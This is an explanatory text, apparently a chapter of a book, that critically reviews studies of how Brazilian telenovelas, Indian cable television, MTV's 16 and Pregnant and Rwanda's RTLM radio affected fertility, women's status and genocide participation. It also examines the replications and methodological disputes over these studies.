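La Ferrara and her colleagues tested in several ways whether births had begun to fall faster in some areas before Globo arrived. They calculated birth rates for each year from 1958 to 2000 and lined the areas up by the year the signal came, from ten years before to ten years after. Births did not fall before the signal came, but they began to fall one year after it and then stayed lower.

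La Ferrara and her colleagues found practically no relation between births in areas without Globo and whether the signal would come later. A recent fall in births did not predict where Globo would go next, either. They also found that a signal in neighbouring areas did not lower births in places that had none, so any spillover must have stayed mostly within the area that had the signal.

Another local change could still have arrived in the same year as the signal. A new factory, for example, might have brought jobs for women to a town and also led Globo to build a relay station there. The yearly analysis would not detect this, because it used each household's wealth recorded in 1991 rather than in each year. But such a coincidence would have to have happened in many areas, even though politicians influenced when stations opened.

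The speed of the fall in births is a little surprising if novelas worked through social norms. A norm about family size might take years to shift, as people watch what their neighbours do. A fall within a year fits better with novelas influencing women who already had several children and were undecided about another.

### When early areas serve as the comparison

Globo reached areas at different dates, so the estimates may also be biased by using early areas as a comparison for later ones. An invented example shows how much this can distort a result.

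Suppose two areas start with 10 births per 100 women, and this rate would fall by 1 every decade without television. Area A gets the signal in the 1970s and area B in the 1980s. In each area, the signal lowers the rate by 0.5 in the first decade and by 1.5 in the second.

| | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 10 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Area B | 10 | 9 | 7.5 |

In the 1970s births fell by 1.5 in A and by 1 in B, so the method correctly estimates television's effect as −0.5. In the 1980s B received the signal and its births fell by 1.5, but births in A fell by 2 because television's effect there was still growing, so television appears to have raised births in B by 0.5. A simple regression on these six figures averages the two results to zero, although television lowered births in both areas. Andrew Goodman-Bacon (2021) showed in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment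 Timing* that such regressions are weighted averages of comparisons like these, including the misleading ones.

If the effect had stayed at 0.5, both comparisons would have given −0.5. If it had faded, the second comparison would have overstated it. The bias in the Brazilian results therefore depends on how the effect changed after the signal arrived. About a third of the areas already had Globo by 1980, near the start of the yearly data.

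The yearly estimate is probably more reliable. In the 2008 draft, the reduction in births appeared soon after the signal arrived and stayed about the same size, which would make the bias small. The census estimate of 0.03 births per woman is more doubtful because it counts all the children a woman has ever had. Even a constant reduction in yearly births would produce a growing gap in that total, so the estimate is likely to be too low. La Ferrara and colleagues have archived their data publicly, so other economists can repeat the analysis with estimators that avoid this bias.

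### Novelas or television in general

Even a sound estimate of the signal's effect would not show that the stories mattered. La Ferrara (2015), in *Mass Media and Social Change*, distinguishes three ways media can affect behaviour: by informing people, by offering role models who change what they want, and by taking up their time. Couples might have had fewer children simply because they spent their evenings watching television. The researchers therefore looked for signs that the content of the novelas made a difference.

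The first sign of the novelas' influence was in the names parents gave their children. Using school records for a random sample of 366 areas, the researchers listed the 20 most common names among children born in about 1994 and compared them with the names of the main characters in that year's novelas. At least one name matched in 33 percent of the areas with Globo's signal and 8.5 percent of those without it. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), a blog post on the published article, describes this as the most striking result.

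The naming pattern is good evidence that people followed the novelas closely enough to copy something from them. But only 47 of the areas had no signal, and the comparison was between places at one time, not before and after the signal arrived. Choosing a character's name is also a much smaller step for parents than deciding against another child.

The second sign came from SBT, a rival network that started in 1980 and showed many imported programmes, including Mexican and American soap operas. The researchers repeated their analysis with SBT's signal in place of Globo's and found no reliable effect on births, even in areas without Globo. If television lowered births just by filling the evening, SBT should have lowered them too. However, SBT's audience was much smaller, which would have made an effect harder to detect, so the result weakens the time-use explanation but does not rule it out.

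Differences between novelas provide a stronger test. Births fell by more in years that followed a novela whose heroine had risen in society. Such plots came and went, so a steady trend towards smaller families would not produce the same pattern. In the 2008 draft, the signal reduced the chance of a birth by 0.5 percentage points for most women, but by 0.8 points for those within four years of the age of a leading character in the previous year's novelas.

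Because this compares women living in the same area in the same year, a new clinic or factory could explain the result only if it affected women of a particular age and that age changed with the casting. The signal had its largest effects on women between 25 and 44, and many heroines were probably in that range, so some of the extra 0.3 points may reflect age rather than resemblance to a character. But the heroines' ages varied a good deal from year to year, which limits how much age could explain.

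These results make it likely that telenovela stories had some influence on births, but they reveal less about how this happened. The census did not record women's opinions, so it cannot show whether a woman came to prefer a small family herself (a personal belief) or came to expect that others would approve of one (a prescriptive norm).

### Separation and divorce

In the 115 novelas studied, 12 percent of the leading women were divorced or separated and 26 percent were unfaithful to their partners. Using the same three censuses and the same spread of Globo's signal, Alberto Chong and La Ferrara (2009) found in *Television and Divorce* that the share of women who were separated or divorced rose significantly after the signal arrived. The increase was larger in small areas, where the signal reached a higher proportion of people, as one would expect if television was the cause.

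The change was small in absolute terms. According to The Communication Initiative, a website about media and development, Chong said the divorce rate rose by an average of 0.1 percentage point when a novela's leading woman was divorced or separated. If he meant the share of women, which the paper measured, that is one woman in a thousand.

The divorce result is also harder to interpret than the one on births. Brazil legalised divorce in 1977, between the first two censuses. The method removes the law's average national effect, but women in towns with courts and lawyers could use the law sooner, and Globo tended to reach those towns earlier. Controls for wealth and schooling would remove only part of this difference in access.

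The census also relied on people's own reports of their marital status. A woman who had left her husband before the 1970 census might have called herself married in 1970 and separated in 1991, because novelas had made separation less shameful to admit. That would be a change in a social norm, but it would not mean that television had ended any marriages.

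## Cable television and women's status in rural India

In rural India, interviewers asked the same women every year about wife-beating, preference for sons and household decisions while cable television was reaching some of their villages. The surveys therefore recorded women's attitudes, which the Brazilian census did not. In *The Power of TV* (2007), the economists Jensen and Oster used the answers to estimate what cable changed. They published a revised version in 2009, and it became one of the best-known studies of television and women's lives.

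### What changed when cable arrived

Until the early 1990s, Indian viewers had only the state broadcaster, which mostly carried government news and information about economic development. Satellite channels then arrived, and in villages an entrepreneur would typically buy a dish and a subscription and run cables to paying homes within about a kilometre. The most popular programmes were game shows and soap operas, including one about a rich industrial family in Mumbai. The women in the soap operas usually had more schooling and fewer children than rural viewers, and many worked outside the home or ran businesses.

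The survey covered 2,700 households in 180 places, mostly villages, across four states and Delhi in 2001, 2002 and 2003. Of these places, 91 had cable throughout and 68 never had it. The estimates depend on the other 21, of which 10 gained cable by the 2002 survey and 11 by the 2003 survey. In the villages that gained cable in 2002, the share of respondents who watched television at least once a week rose from 40 to 80 percent in a year.

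Comparing villages at one point in time gave a misleading answer, as it had in Brazil. Women in villages with cable were more accepting of wife-beating than women elsewhere. The reason was largely that cable was common in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, where women on average accepted beating in 3.0 of the six situations that interviewers described, against 0.9 to 1.9 in the other places. Jensen and Oster therefore measured how each woman's answers changed from year to year. In the 2007 version they reported these results:

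| Outcome | Average level | Estimated change with cable |
|---|---|---|
| Situations, out of six, in which a woman accepts beating | 1.6 | −0.19 |
| Women wanting another child who want a boy next | 55% | −12 points |
| Index of women's autonomy | – | +0.19 standard deviations |
| Girls aged 6 to 10 enrolled in school | 75% | +6 points |
| Children added per year, women aged 35 or under | 0.21 | −0.14 |

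The autonomy index combined answers about who decided on a woman's health care, large purchases and visits to family, whether she needed permission to go out, and whether she could keep money of her own. Cable had no clear effect on the enrolment of boys or of older girls. It also did not change whether younger women wanted more children, so births may have fallen because women waited longer between them.

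Jensen and Oster compared cable's effect on women's autonomy, a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, to about five years of schooling. Among the women surveyed, each extra year of schooling was associated with 0.0335 standard deviations more autonomy, so 0.19 corresponds to roughly five and a half years. The average woman had only about three and a half years of schooling. The comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because schooling and autonomy were only weakly related. A gain of 0.19 standard deviations would move a woman from the 50th percentile of autonomy to about the 58th. The schooling figure is also a simple correlation, not adjusted for wealth or location, so it does not show how much five more years of school would have raised a woman's autonomy.

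### Were attitudes already changing?

Villages with higher incomes and denser populations tended to get cable sooner, and attitudes there might have been improving anyway. Jensen and Oster had only three years of data to check this, but they found that women's answers had barely changed between 2001 and 2002 in the villages that gained cable in 2003. Among the 21 villages, attitudes in 2001 did not predict which would get cable first.

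They also found five villages where cable arrived within three months after a survey. By the time of the survey, the entrepreneur would already have known there were customers, so any local change driving demand should have been visible. Women's status in these villages had, if anything, slightly worsened. These checks all favour Jensen and Oster, but they cover so few villages that they could easily miss a moderate trend.

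The comparison included villages that already had cable, which could also bias the estimates, as with Brazil's early areas. But Jensen and Oster report that their results hardly changed when they compared the 21 villages only with those that never had cable.

### The replication

The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funds evaluations of development programmes, paid the development economists Iversen and Palmer-Jones to re-examine the study. They published a first report, *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India*, in 2014 and a revised one, *All You Need is Cable TV?*, in 2018. Using the data and code that Jensen and Oster supplied, they reproduced nearly all of the published results. They could not check how the interviewers' records had been turned into data, because the raw survey files no longer existed.

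They did find mistakes in the code for school enrolment. Such mistakes are fairly common. In *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), Brodeur, Mikola, Cook and many other researchers checked 110 articles from leading economics and political science journals and found coding errors in about a quarter of them, although more than 85 percent of the results could be fully reproduced. The important question is which of the Indian findings change when the mistakes are corrected.

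Jensen and Oster had described one of the six situations as a wife's family failing to give the expected money or jewellery. The dispute over the wife-beating results began because about 80 percent of women in Tamil Nadu appeared to think this justified a beating, while in a national survey the figure was 3.1 percent. Interviewers had actually asked about a wife who took household money and misused it or spent it on herself, because a suspected dowry murder was in the Tamil Nadu press at the time.

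Cable's effect on this item had also been among the clearest. In the 2009 article, cable reduced the number of situations in which women accepted beating by 0.16. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones left the item out, the reduction was 0.11 and only marginally significant.

*How scientific are scientific replications?*, a post by the economist Berk Özler on the World Bank blog Development Impact, quotes Jensen and Oster's reply that only one of 18 possible ways of building an index from the six questions made the result lose statistical significance. Özler agreed, and called the removal of the strongest item data mining. He also argued that a result has not failed because its margin of error now just includes zero. The figures support him here. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.30 to −0.02 with the item and from −0.23 to 0.01 without it, so the two estimates are quite compatible. The item is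 also still a question about violence. Its wrong description makes comparison with the national survey meaningless, but does not by itself create a difference between villages that gained cable and villages that did not.

Two of the replicators' other checks weaken the finding more. They counted the women who rejected beating in all six situations, which they consider the better measure of a change in status, and found no effect of cable (−0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2). And when they left out Tamil Nadu, cable had no significant effect on the index or any single item. Six of the 21 villages were there, so the estimates were bound to be less precise without them. Even so, the most we can conclude is that cable may have led some women to accept fewer reasons for beating, chiefly in one state.

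The effect on autonomy is more robust. It is more than four times its standard error, and it remained significant when the replicators dropped either of two overlapping questions about visits. They then separated questions about a woman's freedom to do things for herself from those about her household duties, since a wife who decides on large purchases may simply have been left with the job. After this change, the effect disappeared when they used the question "who decides whether you visit family" but remained when they used "do you need permission to visit". Cable's largest single effect was an increase of 8 percentage points in the share of women taking part in decisions about household purchases.

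### Women without schooling

The replicators' most important finding is that cable's estimated effects were much smaller for women with no education, who made up 53.8 percent of the survey. For women with some schooling, cable reduced the number of situations in which they accepted beating by 0.32. For women with none, the estimated reduction was 0.06. The effect on the autonomy index was 0.051 for women with some schooling and 0.010 for women with none.

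Development Impact objected that the 2014 report had tested 54 such differences between groups without allowing for the likelihood that some would appear by chance. This criticism is fair for the finer divisions, such as illiterate women who did or did not watch television, but weaker for the simple division by schooling. Jensen and Oster had reported larger effects among better-educated women in 2007, though they left this out of the 2009 article, and the gap between the two schooling groups is about 2.7 standard errors on both measures. Özler had also criticised the replicators for breaking up the indexes into single questions. In their 2018 article, Iversen and Palmer-Jones answered that Jensen and Oster had done much the same in 2007, and cited earlier arguments that the separate questions may measure different things.

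So the average effect came mostly from the better-educated half, although the data cannot rule out some effect on the others. In Brazil, less educated women responded most to Globo's signal. Jensen and Oster suggested that educated Indian women may have been better at processing what they saw, or may simply have watched more. More viewing cannot be the whole explanation, because many women without schooling also watched. Among those with no television set at home, 38 percent watched every week in villages with cable, compared with 7 percent in villages without it.

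### Enrolment, births and sons

The findings on schooling held up least well. When the replicators recalculated the village figures from the individual records, the effect on young girls' enrolment was no longer significant, and in several age groups enrolment had been unusually low in the year before cable arrived. The replicators asked Jensen and Oster how they had calculated the original village figures, but got no explanation.

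The 2009 article also used government school records from Tamil Nadu, where enrolment seemed to rise with each year of cable. The replicators estimated a rise of about 3.6 percent a year for girls who were 6 or 7 in 2002, but this fell to 0.1 percent after they controlled for the quality of school buildings and English-medium teaching. Some estimates for children a year younger remained positive. But boys' enrolment rose as much as girls', so even a real effect would be weak evidence about girls' status. When villages reported no pupils in some years, Jensen and Oster treated those records as missing, but the replicators saw no reason to.

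The fall in births can be reproduced, but its size is hard to believe. Among all women, cable was associated with 0.09 fewer children added per year, from an average of 0.14, a fall of nearly two-thirds. The villages had had cable for only six or seven months on average when the interviewers returned. By comparison, Globo's signal reduced births in Brazil by about 5 percent. Jensen and Oster acknowledge that their margins of error are wide and that the true effects could be somewhat smaller. The result on sons is also shaky. Interviewers asked only women who wanted another child, so it rests on about 1,700 answers, compared with about 7,000 for beating and autonomy. The 2014 report concluded that the preference for sons might be unrelated to cable.

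All of these doubts stem from the small number of villages. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. Iversen and Palmer-Jones generated 1,000 artificial datasets resembling the Indian survey and found that power was far below this for effects of the size Jensen and Oster reported, unless a village's results barely changed from year to year. A finding from a low-powered study can still be true, but statistically significant estimates from such studies tend to be exaggerated and are more often flukes. The evidence is strong enough to make a fluke unlikely only for autonomy, and the true effect on autonomy is probably smaller than the published one.

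### What women told the interviewers

After watching city life on television for a few months, a woman may learn that educated people disapprove of wife-beating and tell an educated interviewer what she thinks the interviewer wants to hear, even if her own view and her husband's conduct haven't changed. Jensen and Oster raised this possibility themselves. They argued that births and school enrolment are harder to misreport, and that the effects on these suggest the other changes were real too. This argument is weaker than it seemed in 2007, because the enrolment result held up poorly and the fall in births was implausibly large.

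If cable had only taught women to report fewer children, older women should have reported fewer births too, but cable had no effect on the births reported by women over 35. However, those women had only 0.01 births a year, so they had almost none to hide, and this comparison could hardly have detected underreporting.

Actual violence would be a better test, but the evidence on it is indirect. National surveys in India have asked women whether beating is acceptable and whether their husbands beat them, and Iversen and Palmer-Jones point out that acceptance and experience of beating do not always go together. Deliberate attempts to change attitudes and conduct can also change only attitudes. According to the 2018 replication, Dutta, Murgai, Ravallion and van de Walle (2015) found that an entertainment film about India's rural employment scheme improved people's opinion of the scheme but did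 not change what they did or what they received from it.

Jensen and Oster responded that learning the "correct" attitude may be a necessary step towards changing behaviour. That is reasonable, but a woman who has learned what interviewers approve of has learned an outsider's norm, and her neighbours may still think that a husband is entitled to beat his wife. Unlike Bursztyn and his colleagues in Saudi Arabia, the Indian interviewers did not ask people what their neighbours approved of, and they did not interview husbands. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a village's social norms changed, even if every answer was sincere.

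### Programmes that nobody designed to persuade

Cable brought dozens of hours of entertainment, news and advertising, and nobody had planned it as a campaign for women's rights. The survey did not record which programmes women watched, so Jensen and Oster could not link the changes to particular stories the way researchers had with Globo's heroines. They found larger effects where attitudes to women had initially been worse, and took this as a sign that seeing an unfamiliar way of life mattered. That interpretation does not fit well with the small effects among women without schooling, who had some of the least favourable attitudes.

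The content was also mixed. Many Indian soap operas promote traditional family values, and Iversen and Palmer-Jones cite research in which viewers identified with conservative characters even when the script offered more independent ones. Even a 1980s serial from the state broadcaster, written to promote women's equality, did not make its viewers more aware of women's issues.

Women in homes without a television also reported more autonomy after cable came, by 0.018 on an index where the average effect was 0.026. They may have watched at a neighbour's house or copied women who did. Gathering to watch could also have given women a reason to go out and a chance to talk, regardless of the programmes. Because the changes came so fast, the replicators suspect that something else reached the villages along with cable.

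Later research in South Asia has not settled the matter. Ting, Ao and Lin (2014), cited in the 2018 replication, used a wider set of measures and also linked television to better status for women in rural India. They matched women with similar recorded characteristics, which cannot account for unrecorded differences between viewers and non-viewers, and they could not determine how quickly anything changed.

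National figures do not suggest that women's status improved rapidly as television spread. Between the surveys of 1998–99 and 2005–06, acceptance of beating an unfaithful wife rose sharply in all four states that Jensen and Oster studied. The number of girls aged six or under for every 1,000 boys fell from 927 in 2001 to 914 in 2011. Sex-selective abortion was becoming more common in those years, and the figures might have been worse without cable. Cable may have helped women in 21 villages, but its spread was not enough to reverse these national trends.

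## MTV's 16 and Pregnant and the fall in US teenage births

Cable television reached Indian villages in different years, so Jensen and Oster could compare villages that had just received it with villages that did not yet have it. MTV, an American cable channel with a young audience, began showing *16 and Pregnant* across the United States on 11 June 2009. Researchers therefore had no area without the show from which to estimate how many teenagers would have had babies if it had not aired.

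The economists Kearney and Levine (2015), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, tried to get round this by comparing places where MTV was more and less popular. They estimated that the show reduced teenage births by 4.3 percent. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner, whose test for effects before a programme began was described earlier, have disputed the result in a series of papers.

### The show and the timing

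Each episode followed a girl through the last months of pregnancy and the first months of motherhood. Conversable Economist's *How MTV's 16 and Pregnant Reduced Teen Pregnancy* (2015) quotes Kearney and Levine's summary of 47 girls' stories. Thirty-six of the girls were using no contraception when they conceived. By the end of the episodes, 24 of 44 relationships with the baby's father had collapsed or were badly strained, and in eight pregnancies the mother or baby had a serious health problem.

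MTV did not make the show as a campaign, and some critics feared that it glamorised teenage pregnancy by turning the girls into celebrities. Kearney and Levine thought it discouraged pregnancy by showing how hard early motherhood is. If so, it probably worked more by changing viewers' own beliefs than their ideas of what other people approved of.

Births per 1,000 girls aged 15 to 19 fell about 2.5 percent a year from 1991 to 2008, from 61.8 to 40.2, and then 7.5 percent a year to 29.4 in 2012. The show first aired early in this steeper fall but cannot have started it. Jaeger and colleagues found that the fall sped up around 2008, when the recession began, and a baby conceived on the night of the first episode would not have been due until March 2010.

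### Predicting who watched

A show about teenage pregnancy may attract more viewers where teenage pregnancy is common or rising, so Kearney and Levine could not measure its effect just by comparing places with more and fewer viewers. They used instrumental variables, a method that replaces actual viewing with viewing predicted from something that does not affect the outcome in any other way. They based the prediction on MTV's ratings in each place in the year before the show started.

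They had data for 205 media markets, which are areas that share the same local television stations. One ratings point means that 1 percent of people aged 12 to 24 were watching. For each market they counted teenage births by the quarter in which the mother conceived, from 2005 to 2010. Leaving out some detail, they estimated

ln(b_jt) = α_j + θ_t + β(R_j × Post_t) + controls + ε_jt

Here b_jt is the teenage birth rate in market j for conceptions in quarter t. α_j is a constant for each market and θ_t is a constant for each quarter, like those for areas and years in the Brazilian study. R_j is the predicted rating for *16 and Pregnant* and its spin-offs, and Post_t equals 1 once the show started and 0 before. The controls are the local unemployment rate and the Black and Hispanic shares of the population. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the birth rate, β gives a percentage change.

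In markets where MTV's ratings had been one point higher before the show began, 16 and Pregnant later rated about 1.5 points higher, and teenage births fell by about 3.6 percent more. Dividing 3.6 by 1.5 gives a 2.4 percent reduction in births for each ratings point of the show. The national reduction of 4.3 percent corresponds to an average rating of about 1.8 points. It covers births conceived between June 2009 and the end of 2010, and amounts to 24 percent of the fall in that period. Since every market had some viewers, Kearney and Levine had to extrapolate to a hypothetical market with no viewers.

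The January 2014 draft of *Media Influences on Social Outcomes* had given a larger figure of 5.7 percent, about a third of the fall.

### Searches and tweets

Kearney and Levine also looked for signs that the show made teenagers think about contraception. Google searches and tweets naming the show jumped when MTV broadcast a new episode, and in some of their analyses, searches and tweets about birth control and abortion did too. In PBS's *Watching reality TV leads lower teen birth rates, study finds*, Levine cited viewers who called the show "the best form of birth control".

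Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2019), in *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, reproduced these results but questioned the choice of days. Kearney and Levine's national Twitter analysis used only the 336 days in weeks with new episodes, out of 1,461 days of data. Within the broadcast seasons, birth control's share of all tweets was about a fifth higher on the day after an episode than on other days, even after Jaeger and colleagues corrected some broadcast dates. But when they used all the data, the share on the day of an episode was about 31 percent lower than before the show existed, and also lower than between seasons. (They write 45 percent, which is how much higher the share was before the show than on episode days.)

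Neither baseline is ideal. The number of tweets a day grew twelvefold between the show's first season and its 2012 season, so people tweeting in early 2009 were a poor comparison for people tweeting later. The rise on the day after an episode is reasonable evidence that the show got people talking about birth control. The evidence is weaker for searches about how to get contraception, which are a step closer to using it. In Kearney and Levine's national data, these searches had no reliable link with new episodes. Kearney and Levine did find a link when they compared states, but only 12 or 15 states had the data.

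### MTV's audience and the recession

Earlier MTV ratings are a fair stand-in for exposure only if, without the show, births would have fallen at the same rate where MTV was popular as where it was not. Jaeger and colleagues argued that the rates would have differed. Black residents made up 7.6 percent of the female population in the quarter of markets where MTV was least popular and 20.3 percent in the quarter where it was most popular. Between 2005 and 2010, teenage births fell by 1.9 percent a year among white girls, 2.9 percent among Black girls and 6.3 percent among Hispanic girls. Kearney and Levine controlled for the size of each group, but their equation used the same national trend for all of them.

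Jaeger and colleagues let the trend in teenage births vary with each market's Black and Hispanic shares and its unemployment rate in 2005. The show's estimated effect on births nationally shrank from a 4.3 percent reduction to roughly 0.4 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Adjusting for the ethnic shares alone cut the estimate to about a third of its original size, while adjusting for unemployment alone hardly changed it.

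Kearney and Levine (2018) called this overfitting in their reply, *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*. MTV's popularity is correlated with ethnicity, so adding trends for ethnicity may absorb some of the show's real effect. That is possible, but the overlap is modest. The correlation between a market's MTV rating and its Black share was 0.41, so one accounts for only about 17 percent of the variation in the other.

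Kearney and Levine's better argument concerns white teenagers. Births to white teenagers seem to have followed similar trends in markets with high and low MTV ratings before the show, and Kearney and Levine estimated that each ratings point then reduced them by 2.4 percent. Different trends among Black and Hispanic girls do not obviously explain that reduction. When Jaeger and colleagues gave each market its own trend, the estimate for white girls became an increase of 1.0 percent, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 2.1 percent to a rise of 4.1 percent. That interval allows for a smaller fall but just excludes one of 2.4 percent. Kearney and Levine objected that separate trends for every market leave little variation in which to find an effect.

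Black and Hispanic young women watched the show at least as much as white women did, yet Kearney and Levine found no clear effect on their births. They explained that the estimate depends on how many extra viewers MTV's earlier popularity brought in, and that this could differ from average viewership. They also noted that the estimate was larger for Hispanic girls than for white girls, though much less certain.

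### An effect before the show existed

Jaeger and colleagues ran a test on data from before the show, pretending that it had begun in each of eleven quarters from mid-2005 to early 2008. They estimated a fall in births in all eleven cases, nine of them significant at the lenient 10 percent level and four at the usual 5 percent. With a false start in early 2007, the estimated fall was 3.3 percent for each point of MTV's rating, almost the same as the 3.6 percent for the real show.

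Nine out of eleven is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because each test shared nearly all its data with the next and none of the results stayed significant after the strictest correction for running many tests. Even so, a method that finds almost the full effect two years early is hard to trust.

Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, ran a placebo test that treated the show as if it had started in early 2008. They estimated a 1.3 percent fall in teenage births per point of MTV's rating, which was not significantly different from zero, and took this as a sign that trends had been parallel. But the 95 percent interval ran from a 4.6 percent fall to a 2.0 percent rise. That range includes the 3.6 percent fall they found for the real show, so the test could not distinguish the placebo estimate from the real one.

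They had more success when they pointed out that an earlier version of the critique had allowed each market its own curved trend. With those trends, the estimate for the original period was a third smaller but still significant, which would make the national effect about 2.9 percent. The estimate was also significant in two of three longer periods. In data beginning in 2000 or later, none of the false start dates produced a significant fall. One produced a significant rise of 2.2 percent per ratings point, nearly as large as the fall Kearney and Levine had attributed to the show.

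The timing of the fall in births is another reason for doubt. According to *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* (Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner, 2016), the show's ratings almost tripled in its first year. Kearney and Levine gave each market one average rating for the whole period, so if viewing drove the fall, their estimate should have grown with the audience. Instead it shrank from 1.9 percent per rating point in the first three quarters to 1.5 percent in the next three. The show may have had its strongest effect while it was new, but a recession that had already begun would produce the same pattern.

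### Percentages or numbers of births

Kahn-Lang and Lang (2019), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences*, used the dispute to examine the method, asking what it means for two places to change "alike" when they start at different levels. Suppose the teenage birth rate falls from 45 to 36 per 1,000 in a market where MTV is popular, and from 30 to 24 in one where it is not. Both rates fell by 20 percent, so an analysis in logarithms, like Kearney and Levine's, would show no effect. An analysis of the rates themselves would give the show an estimated effect of 3 fewer births per 1,000.

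Whether to compare percentage falls or falls in the rate itself depends on why births were falling. If unintended pregnancies were becoming rarer while intended ones were not, places with high birth rates might see larger percentage falls even without the show. If intended pregnancies were falling and were about equally common everywhere, equal falls in the rate itself would be more likely. Kahn-Lang and Lang did not choose between these explanations. They advised researchers without a good reason to prefer one measure to check whether their result also holds with the other.

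They also warned against treating a statistically insignificant difference in earlier trends as proof that the trends were parallel. For example, boys and girls grow at much the same pace for years, and then girls reach puberty first. A researcher who knew nothing about puberty could credit the resulting gap in height to whatever else happened to girls at that age. Kearney and Levine acknowledged that their own estimates slope downwards before the show. By a rough calculation, continuing that slope would account for about a quarter of the later fall, but the margins of error are wide enough to allow a much steeper slope.

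Kahn-Lang and Lang did agree with Kearney and Levine that a long run of earlier years is not always a better guide than a short one, and that adding trends can hide a real effect. In an invented example, a treatment with a delayed benefit produced an average gain of 1, but adding a separate trend for the treated group changed the estimate to a loss of 0.5. They also considered the recession a serious concern regardless of the earlier trends.

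### Where the dispute stands

In 2018 Kearney and Levine stood by their conclusion but were open to changing it in light of future research. Jaeger and colleagues accept that the show may have affected births but deny that anyone has demonstrated it. A separate study by Trudeau, which Jaeger and colleagues discuss in their 2016 paper, found no effect on births when it compared younger teenagers with women aged 19 and over, though an analysis using the show's ratings did find a fall in births among younger teenagers. Both age groups could watch the show, so the study does little to resolve the disagreement.

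The 4.3 percent figure is not reliable enough to use. The result for white teenagers is consistent with some effect, but a difference between ethnic groups that had nothing to do with television could have produced much of the overall estimate. Journalists have been less cautious, and WBUR's *How '16 and Pregnant' contributed to dropping teenage birth rates* (2025) still gave the 5.7 percent from the 2014 draft, ten years after Kearney and Levine had lowered it.

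### Influences that reach everyone at once

Researchers had unusually good data on teenage births, with quarterly records for the whole country. But the show launched everywhere at once, so they could rely only on differences in how much people watched, and whatever leads people to watch may also affect what they do.

The method could also miss a real effect. In Kearney and Levine's equation, θ_t absorbs whatever changed across the whole country in a given quarter. If the show had made teenage pregnancy less acceptable everywhere, through news coverage and talk at school as well as viewing, θ_t would have absorbed that change along with the effect of the recession, and the estimate would include only the extra effect in places with more viewers. This limitation matters especially for social norms, and it applies equally to a chatbot released to a whole country on one day.

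A broadcaster could solve both problems by starting a programme in different regions on randomly chosen dates, as the campaign for governor of Texas did with its advertisements, provided that talk and news coverage did not spread the message to a region before the programme aired there. More data on births after the launch would not solve either problem.

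## Hate radio in the Rwandan genocide

During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, presenters on the radio station RTLM urged listeners to kill Tutsi, an ethnic minority. Hills blocked the station's signal in most of the country, so researchers can compare villages that could hear it with nearby villages that could not. RTLM has become the standard example of a broadcaster blamed for mass violence, but estimates of how much violence it caused still differ widely.

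### The station and its listeners

Tutsi made up about 10 percent of Rwanda's population in 1991. They had been the ruling elite before independence in 1962, when politicians from the Hutu majority took over. In 1990 a rebel army of mostly Tutsi refugees invaded from Uganda, and it signed a peace agreement with the government in August 1993. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the plane of the Hutu president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Within days Hutu extremists had seized the government and begun a campaign to kill the Tutsi. Soldiers and militias led the killing, and hundreds of thousands of civilians joined in. It ended in July, when the rebels defeated the army. Conservative estimates put the number of dead at 500,000 or more. Ohio State University's *Reflecting on the genocide in Rwanda 30 years later* (2024) gives 1 million, including deaths in the civil war.

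Hutu hardliners founded RTLM (Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines) in 1993 with the president's backing. It soon became more popular than the state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda, and after the president's death it was in effect the voice of the new government. Its presenters joked, gossiped and played popular music. They also called Tutsi *inyenzi* (cockroaches), called killing "work", and sometimes announced the names and hiding places of people to attack. In 2003 a United Nations tribunal convicted two of the station's founders of genocide.

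In the 1991 census 34 percent of households owned a radio, but many people listened together. A survivor told Li (2004, *Echoes of violence*) that groups of up to 100 gathered outdoors to hear RTLM and plan the next day's activities. Many of the Rwandans Li interviewed in 2000 recalled comparing the stations, arguing about them and doubting what they heard.

### Villages in and out of range

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) adapted the terrain design that Olken used in Java. RTLM had a main transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the north-west, and a weaker one in the capital, Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott used engineers' software to predict the signal strength for squares of land 90 metres across, then calculated the share of each village's area that could receive the station. The average share was 19 percent.

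RTLM's founders probably put the transmitters where they expected sympathetic listeners, so simply comparing places with good and bad reception would be misleading. Yanagizawa-Drott instead compared villages within the same commune, a local government area, and held constant their distance from the transmitter, their altitude and how hilly they were. The remaining differences in reception depended mainly on whether a hill happened to stand between the village and the transmitter, and they were not reliably related to any of the village characteristics he checked.

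He measured participation by the number of people whom each village's community court later prosecuted for violence. The courts had prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly militia members, and about 433,000 for violence as ordinary civilians. Leaving out some detail, he estimated

log(h_ic) = βr_ic + πX_ic + γ_c + ε_ic

Here h_ic is the number of people prosecuted in village i of commune c, r_ic is the share of the village with RTLM coverage, X_ic stands for distance, altitude and other characteristics, and γ_c is a constant for each commune. β was about 0.5, so a village with full coverage would have had 62 to 69 percent more people prosecuted than one with none. However, only 104 of the 1,065 villages in the study had reception over even half their area. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage, or about 23 percentage points, was associated with 12 to 13 percent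 more participation.

Prosecutions are an imperfect record of who took part. If RTLM led to more deaths, it also left fewer witnesses, which would make the estimate too low. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore also used a household survey from 1999 and 2000, in which mothers reported how many of their children had died. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more children, mainly sons, but only if the family had lived in the village during the genocide. This fits the historical evidence that the killers targeted men and boys most. The survey data did not come from the courts, so they are good evidence that the way the courts worked does not explain the main result.

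### From villages to the whole country

Yanagizawa-Drott then estimated how many people would have taken part if RTLM had never broadcast:

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia violence | 77,000 | 22,000 | 29% |
| Violence by ordinary civilians | 433,000 | 28,000 | 6.5% |
| All violence | 510,000 | 51,000 | 9.9% |

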